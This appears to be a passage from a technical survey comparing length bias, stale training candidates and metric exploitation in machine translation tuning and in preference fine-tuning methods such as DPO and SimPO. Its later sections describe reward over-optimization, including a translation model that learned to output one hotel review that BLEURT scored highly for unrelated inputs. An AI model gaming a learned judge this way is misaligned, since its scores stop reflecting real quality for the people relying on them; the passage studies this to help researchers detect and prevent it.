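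Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. A translation can only lose probability as it grows, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it scored lower than the best complete one so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search with ten candidates had a BLEU score of 30.3, compared with 2.1 for exact search, because it usually missed the most probable output.

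*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes the empty output as commonly the most probable one. A wider beam is more likely to find short outputs with high probability, so translations become shorter. Koehn and Knowles reported this in 2017, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example in which BLEU peaks at a beam size of ten and then falls as translations become too short.

The usual remedy for short translations is length normalization. It raised exact search's BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4 and its length ratio from 0.74 to 1.03 on the sentences for which the search finished in time. Beam search without normalization still scored higher, with a BLEU of 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that normalization gives translations roughly the right length but doesn't correct the model's underlying error.

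Sequence-level training can also correct the length, if the metric penalizes short outputs. Neubig (2016), in *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Japanese-English model whose translations were only 89.9% as long as the reference translations. Minimum risk training raised the length to 97.3% and BLEU from 22.9 to 25.7. Simply rewarding extra words during decoding raised BLEU to 24.7, so better length could account for almost two thirds of the gain from minimum risk training. All of Neubig's single models remained 1% to 3% too short after minimum risk training. The loss was based on BLEU+1, so the bias that affected PRO may have contributed.

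Edunov and colleagues used length normalization inside the training losses, to avoid favoring short sequences and to make scores comparable across lengths.

### Summed and averaged scores in a preference pair

In decoding, a summed log-probability favors short outputs. In training on preference pairs, it can make outputs longer. Consider two answers to the same question:

| | Long answer | Short answer | Lead of the long answer |
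|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 40 | 20 | – |
| Average log-probability | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Summed log-probability | −32 | −20 | −12 |

The model ranks the long answer first by average log-probability and the short answer first by summed log-probability. If people prefer the long answer, a logistic loss on the difference between the sums, with $\beta = 0.1$, is 1.46, and its gradient with respect to that difference is 77% of the maximum. If they prefer the short answer, the loss is only 0.26 and the gradient 23% of the maximum. The gradient is therefore more than three times as large when people prefer the long answer. If the short answer's log-probability stays the same, the long answer's average must rise above −0.5 for its sum to be higher. Across many such pairs, training raises the probability of long texts more than that of short ones.

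DPO avoids this imbalance at the start of training because it scores how much an answer's log-probability has changed from the reference model's, and that change is initially zero for answers of any length. But it sums the changes over all tokens, so if every token's log-probability rises by 0.05, the long answer's score rises twice as much as the short one's. When the preferred responses are longer, DPO can therefore also lower its loss by raising the log-probability of every token.

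### How much longer DPO makes answers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the dispreferred ones, averaging 79.6 versus 75.7 tokens for the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. Yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. In the dialogue task, most of this growth came in the first tenth of a pass through the data. A smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, led to longer answers.

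Park and colleagues suggest that DPO's score becomes biased toward length outside the training data. Length and score had little or no correlation on the original responses, but length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in the score on answers written by the trained model.

But some of the correlation between an answer's length and its DPO score is automatic. The tokens a model generates are, on average, more probable under that model than under the reference model. DPO's score adds up these differences in log-probability, so longer answers tend to get higher scores even if the model has learned no preference for length. If the average difference is 0.1 per token, the total is about 10 for a 100-token answer and 20 for a 200-token one. The high correlation therefore does not prove that a bias in the score caused the longer answers.

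Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ times an answer's length from its reward in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then gives

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)] + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

This is another margin, set by the difference in length instead of quality. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the initial push is 0.38 instead of 0.50 if the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

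The penalty kept answers much closer to their original length, with no statistically significant change in GPT-4's ratings. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalized models wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The gain is not due to the penalty alone, since the smaller $\beta$ also let the models move further from the reference model.

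### SimPO's length-normalized score

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's score with the average log-probability per token, written $\bar{s}(y)$ here, and added a constant margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar{s}(y_w) - \bar{s}(y_l)] - \gamma\big).$$

They wanted the training score to match the average log-probability that decoding roughly maximizes. DPO's score often ranks responses differently from this average. When they trained a model with DPO, average log-probability misordered almost half of the pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes this mismatch as frequent.

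SimPO's components were not new. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues trace its lack of a reference model to contrastive preference optimization and its length normalization to ORPO. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues cite earlier uses of averaged log-probability in beam search. They do not cite the length-normalized losses of Edunov's group or BRIO, or any of the work on PRO's length bias.

An ablation tested each component by removing it. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the effect of answer length on the judge.

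| Loss | Mistral, base model | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Removing length normalization hurt performance the most and led to long, repetitive answers. Preferred responses that were shorter than their rivals also ended up with lower rewards than those rivals, as the worked example would suggest. Scale may explain part of the drop, though. With SimPO's usual $\beta$ of 2 or more, the summed difference of −12 in the example becomes −24 or lower, far out on the logistic curve. Contrastive preference optimization also uses sums, and it too did poorly in these tests (9.8% and 23.8%) with a $\beta$ of at most 0.1, so scale is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

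The constant margin helped less, and making it too large lowered the win rate. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred answer cancels the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the other's. For two 40-token answers, that is a difference of 20 in total log-probability, which makes the preferred answer almost 500 million times as likely as the other. At that point, the loss still pushes them apart at half its maximum strength. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) connects this continuing push to overconfidence, because it raises the scores of the preferred tokens whether or not they are factually correct.

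Length normalization did not keep answers short in every case. The following results are for the Mistral base model, with lengths in characters.

| Training | Average length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 914 | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| DPO | 1,477 | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 1,335 | 17.4% | 12.8% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 1,827 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
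| SimPO | 1,868 | 21.4% | 20.8% |

SimPO's answers were twice as long as the starting model's and 26% longer than DPO's. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, which already wrote long answers, both methods shortened them slightly, from 1,899 characters to 1,837 with DPO and 1,825 with SimPO. The change in length therefore depends on the starting model as well as the loss.

Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO barely exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. The instruction-tuned Mistral model is an exception in their results, with a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% and a raw win rate of 34.8%. The length adjustment also compares SimPO's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's rather than the starting model's, so it does not measure how much training lengthened SimPO's answers.

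### Which causes the two periods share

Length-biased judgments of quality affected both machine translation and preference fine-tuning, but the direction of the bias changed. In translation, the direction depended on the metric. Tuning on BLEU+1 led to short outputs, and Guzmán and colleagues note that tuning on TER usually does too. They also cite work in which tuning with MERT on METEOR, which rewards covering the reference translation, made translations extremely long.

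In preference fine-tuning, the usual bias is toward long answers. Park and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's win rates for 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. This bias can distort comparisons. With the instruction-tuned Mistral model, contrastive preference optimization nearly doubled the length of answers, to 3,245 characters, and beat DPO on raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%. After win rates were adjusted for length, it trailed DPO by three points.

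The training pairs in both periods also differed in length. PRO's runaway training began when the better candidates were about 1% longer than the worse ones, and DPO doubled the length of answers from pairs that differed by 5% to 8%. In both cases, models could learn from the pairs that slightly longer outputs were better, but not at what length this stopped being true. The size of the difference therefore doesn't reliably predict how much outputs will grow. The error spread differently in each case, because PRO kept adding bad candidates to its training data, while Park's models grew verbose on a fixed set of pairs.

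The third cause, a score that depends on length, makes preference fine-tuning more like neural translation than like PRO. PRO's systems could correct their length by changing the word penalty, although the metric set the wrong target. In neural translation, summed log-probabilities made decoded outputs too short, so researchers divided the sum by length. SimPO uses the same division in training to keep outputs from becoming too long.

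Several newer methods also change the score. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length. It changes how the loss computes likelihood so that verbosity counts for less. This shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance. For mathematical reasoning, *MDPO* (2025) adopts SimPO's averaged score to discourage longer but worse solutions.

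*TAB-PO* (2026) applies the idea to structured outputs, such as lists of records extracted from a document. A document with many records has a long output, which would contribute more to the gradient because it has more tokens, even if its records were easy to extract. *TAB-PO* weights some tokens more than others, so it divides each output's weighted log-likelihood by the sum of its token weights instead of the number of tokens.

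## Did stale candidates and imperfect metrics cause the same trouble again?

Every sequence-level loss depends on the candidates it compares and how they are ranked. Both caused problems in translation, and similar problems have appeared in preference fine-tuning. Candidates generated before training become less useful as the model changes, and the model can learn to exploit errors in the ranking.

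### Reachable targets

MERT kept adding newly decoded translations to its candidate sets. Macherey and colleagues explain that this was meant to keep the weights from overfitting the old lists or settling in a poor local optimum.

Methods that update toward one particular translation, such as MIRA, also need a target that the system can produce. A target is reachable if the decoder can build it from the phrase table within its limits on reordering. Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2006), in *An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation*, compared three ways of choosing a target. They used the perceptron, a simple online algorithm that adds the target's features to the weights and subtracts those of the system's current output:

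$$w \leftarrow w + h(\text{target}) - h(\text{output}).$$

- Bold updating uses the human translation as the target and skips the sentence if that translation is unreachable.
- Local updating uses the translation with the highest BLEU on the current k-best list.
- Hybrid updating uses the human translation when it is reachable and the local target otherwise.

The system was trained on 5,000 French sentences from the European Parliament. It could produce the human translation for only 1,296 of them when it had to keep phrases in their original order, and for 1,601 when it could swap neighboring phrases. The table shows BLEU on development data.

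| Update | Fixed phrase order | Swaps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Local | 34.6 | 34.7 |
| Hybrid | 34.5 | 33.6 |

Local and hybrid updating both used every sentence, so a shortage of data can't explain the 1.1-point gap between them when swaps were allowed. Liang and colleagues blame bad phrase pairs, as Chiang later did with his pretzel sentence. In one case, the system could reproduce the human translation only by matching a French apostrophe to the English word "a". Allowing swaps made more of these matches possible. Bold updating raised BLEU on the training data to 80, compared with 40 for local updating, but this didn't improve its translations of new sentences.

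Search errors may also have contributed. If beam search misses a human translation that scores higher than its output, the perceptron changes weights that already rank the two correctly. This can't happen when the target comes from the k-best list, because the output is the highest-scoring entry on that list.

Neural models give every string of tokens some probability, and Edunov and colleagues considered reachability less of an issue for them. The target's probability matters instead, and it can be very low for text written by people or by other models.

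### Stale candidates in neural translation

Edunov and colleagues compared online candidates, regenerated each time a sentence came up in training, with offline candidates, generated once before training. They trained a neural model on the expected risk together with a token-level loss, using five candidates per sentence. The model scored 32.85 BLEU with online candidates and 32.44 with offline ones. Token-level training alone had scored 32.21, so the offline version kept only about a third of the improvement. But offline training processed data 26 times as fast, because generating text one token at a time is much slower than computing a loss on existing text.

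Their explanation is that the model may learn to tell the old candidates apart after a single update. Suppose a candidate set contains only "The train leaves at nine tomorrow" and "The train leaves at ten tomorrow". Once the model ranks them correctly by a wide enough margin, a hinge loss on the pair is zero. If the same update has made "The train leaves nine" more probable, the loss cannot correct this, because that sentence is not in the set.

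Edunov and colleagues suggested two compromises for future work: regenerating the candidates only once every several batches, and mixing fresh candidates with older ones, as MERT did.

### How fresh do preference pairs have to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in effect tested the use of stale candidates in preference fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, and varied how often they updated that copy. For math problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For ordinary chat prompts, a reward model chose the best and worst responses.

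The table shows accuracy on the Math500 math problems and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. It includes GRPO for comparison.

| Training | Steps between updates of the copy | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
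| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO on both tasks. Its pairs also came from the starting model's own responses, so training on text by other writers does not explain the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the copy in some runs, which may also have helped. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller but still more than 20 points.

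On Math500, updating the copy that generates candidates every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, within standard errors of more than a point. Candidates have to be recent, but they need not come from the latest model. This makes training more efficient, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between updates.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that fresh samples only partly explain why iterative DPO works better than training directly on the original comparisons. Iterative DPO first fits a separate preference model to those comparisons. The language model then generates several responses to each new prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. Developers can repeat the generating, picking and training several times.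 All the information about what people prefer still comes from the original comparisons, so it is unclear why this beats training on them directly.

Zhang and colleagues used a "golden" reward model instead of people to relabel Anthropic's dialogue data and later to judge the results. They trained language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and started the preference model from the same checkpoint as the language model. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both sizes. The separate preference model also estimated the golden model's preferences better than the DPO-trained model's own scores did, and it ranked newly generated responses more accurately.

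Their method, DP3O, therefore uses the separate preference model without generating new responses. If that model gives the preferred response a probability $q$ of winning, and $d$ is the lead in DPO's score, the basic loss is

$$L = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Ordinary DPO corresponds to $q = 1$. With $q = 0.8$, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite value, $d = 1.39$. The full method mixes these probabilities with the original labels. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train.

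The controlled experiment may overstate the advantage of a separate preference model because the golden judge was itself a reward model, and its judgments may be easier for a second reward model to imitate than human judgments. Still, the result supports the claim in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) that better offline methods could close the gap in some settings.

Fresh samples help most when the judge scores them accurately. A program that checks answers to math problems is as accurate late in training as at the start. BLEU can score any new translation immediately if a reference translation exists. People can't compare new responses every few training steps, so developers usually rely on a learned judge, which may become less accurate as the responses grow less like those it was trained on.

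### Tuning translation systems to different metrics

Och had expected better metrics to lead directly to better translations. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) tested this by using MERT to tune the same systems to different metrics. BLEU and NIST both count matching n-grams, but NIST gives more weight to informative ones. TER counts edits, and METEOR matches individual words, including by stem and synonym. These are some of the Arabic-English results (lower TER is better).

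| Tuned to | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 46.1 | 45.3 | 49.7 |
| NIST | 46.3 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| TER | 45.6 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| METEOR | 41.2 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| METEOR with equal weights | 45.0 | 45.8 | 49.8 |

Compared with tuning to BLEU, tuning to METEOR raised the METEOR score by 1.3 points but lowered the BLEU score by almost five. The standard version of METEOR gives much more weight to covering the reference translation than to avoiding extra words. Weighting the two equally removed most of that drop.

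Systems sometimes scored higher on the test metric when they were tuned on a different one. The Arabic system tuned to NIST had slightly higher BLEU than the one tuned to BLEU. In Chinese-English, tuning to BLEU with n-grams of up to three words gave a standard BLEU score 0.7 points higher than tuning to standard BLEU.

Cer and colleagues then paid people online to compare translations of 200 sentences per language. Three people judged each comparison, which showed two machine translations and a human one. In Chinese-English, the judges preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to TERp, an extended version of TER, in 57.5% of cases, even though earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. In Arabic-English, the same two systems were practically tied.

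The strongest result was for Arabic, where people preferred the system tuned on BLEU in 62% of cases over one tuned on a version of METEOR that its developers had fitted to human rankings. Only three of the 25 comparisons in the published table are statistically significant at the 5% level, and one or two of those could be due to chance. Many of the systems were about equally good, even where the metrics disagreed sharply.

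A metric can agree well with human judgments and still be a poor training target. One possible reason is that the translation system can't act on what the metric measures. TER allows phrases to change places and the simpler word error rate does not, yet tuning to each gave nearly the same results. Cer and colleagues suspected that their phrase-based systems lacked the features to take advantage of better reordering. Tuning to TERp was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in test BLEU over five runs, compared with 0.3 for tuning to BLEU.

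Training can also find bad translations that score well on the metric. For example, BLEU without its brevity penalty would favor extremely short translations. A neural model has more room to exploit such a flaw than a phrase-based system with 14 or 16 weights, because it can change almost all of its output.

### Universal translations

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example. The researchers used minimum risk training to optimize neural translation models for several metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings from a translation and a reference translation. When they trained an English-German model to optimize BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero.

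The model had learned to output nearly the same German hotel review for many different inputs, praising the location and the staff twice. Two versions of this review accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, gave the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

The next table shows how much the English-German scores changed when each metric reached its highest value. COMET is another neural metric trained on human ratings, BERTScore compares the vectors a language model assigns to words, and BARTScore uses the probability a language model gives to a text. A change of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

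| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| COMET | −15% | −3% | +2% | +13% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

Training on BARTScore failed in a different way. In German-English, it made the model write long strings of "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Training on COMET did not collapse, but a lower BLEU score is hard to interpret because a good translation can use different words from the reference. Scores on UniTE, another neural metric, improved along with COMET scores, but the two metrics use the same pretrained language model, so they may share some of its mistakes.

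Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English-German training data. These reviews probably made similar sentences easy for the model to generate, so such sentences could appear among its candidates and receive high scores. Risk training would then make them more likely to appear again. The group suspects that BLEURT scores these sentences highly because its own training data came from similar translation datasets. Training on BLEURT caused no comparable collapse when the models translated into English.

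Adding a token-level loss prevented the collapse in English-German. Results were best when the risk had 40% or 60% of the total weight. Training on the average of two metrics also worked, because a sentence that BLEURT scored too high usually had a low score on the other metric. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone and 11.55 when they combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. The human translations also had 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output from training on the combined metrics was different.

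### Over-optimization with preference losses

Researchers who study reward models call this problem over-optimization, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stops improving or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it with a "gold" reward model in place of people, because human judgments are expensive to collect. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized outputs for the second model's score, and tracked the gold score. How the gold score changed depended on the optimization method, and the pattern varied smoothly with the size of the second reward model.

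Stronger selection can still improve outputs when the judge's errors are ordinary noise. Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If the chosen response scores 2 points above average, on average 1 point comes from quality and 1 from error. At 4 points above average, 2 points come from each, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. Quality falls when the very highest scores come mainly from the judge's mistakes, as they did with the hotel review.

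Direct preference losses have the same problem, even though they leave out the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and at different limits on KL divergence. IPO's finite target for the gap between responses therefore did not prevent it.

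The method in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is closely comparable to the older translation work. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples several translations and chooses the one most similar, on average, to the others. It needs no human translation, but it is slow because it generates and compares many samples for every sentence. Yang, Chen and colleagues ranked the samples by their average BLEURT similarity to one another and trained a language model with DPO to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The model could then produce a good translation in one pass.

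This worked well with suitable settings. On a 2022 English-Chinese test set, training raised the BLEURT score of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ-mt model from 59.0 to 67.6, slightly above the 66.8 that the original model reached when each translation was chosen from 32 samples. The COMET score, which was not used to select the training pairs, rose from 79.1 to 83.7.

But the result depended strongly on $\beta$, which controls how far the model can move from the reference model. These are the scores for Chinese-English:

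| β | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 | 77.0 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 | 77.9 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 | 76.1 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 | 71.3 |

With the strongest constraint, all three metrics improved. At $\beta = 0.3$, BLEURT peaked, but BLEU had lost more than a quarter of its starting value and COMET had also fallen. Yang and colleagues noticed that small values of $\beta$ led to repetitive translations, so the divergence between the metrics reflected more than differences in wording. They did not collect human ratings, which would have shown where quality began to decline.

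The original model generated the samples before DPO training began. Offline candidates therefore do not protect a model from over-optimization. A model can learn a general tendency from old pairs and greatly exaggerate it in new outputs, as DPO-trained models did with small differences in length.

The choice of pairs mattered here too. With 32 samples per sentence, training on only the best and worst gave a BLEURT score of 63.9, while training on every pair of adjacent samples in the ranking gave 60.4. PRO had likewise discarded pairs of similar quality.

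### Can developers repair the judge?

BLEU is a short formula, so researchers could find and correct the smoothing flaw that had shortened PRO's translations. BLEURT also stays fixed during training, but nobody can find its weaknesses by reading a formula; Yan and colleagues found the hotel review by training a model against the metric.

Developers can retrain a learned reward by collecting responses it scored too highly, asking people to judge them, and adding these judgments to its training data. MERT similarly added newly found bad translations to its candidate sets, but BLEU could score those automatically, whereas a reward model needs new human judgments. BLEURT was also trained on human ratings, so its developers could retrain it the same way. Yan and colleagues recommend balancing the training data of both metrics and translation models so that no type of sentence is too common.

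In iterative DPO as Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers fit the preference model once, then repeat only the generation, ranking and training. The candidates stay recent, but the preference model that ranks them was trained only on responses from the original dataset. A model trained with DPO directly on human comparisons has no separate preference model to retrain, so correcting its mistakes requires new preference pairs.
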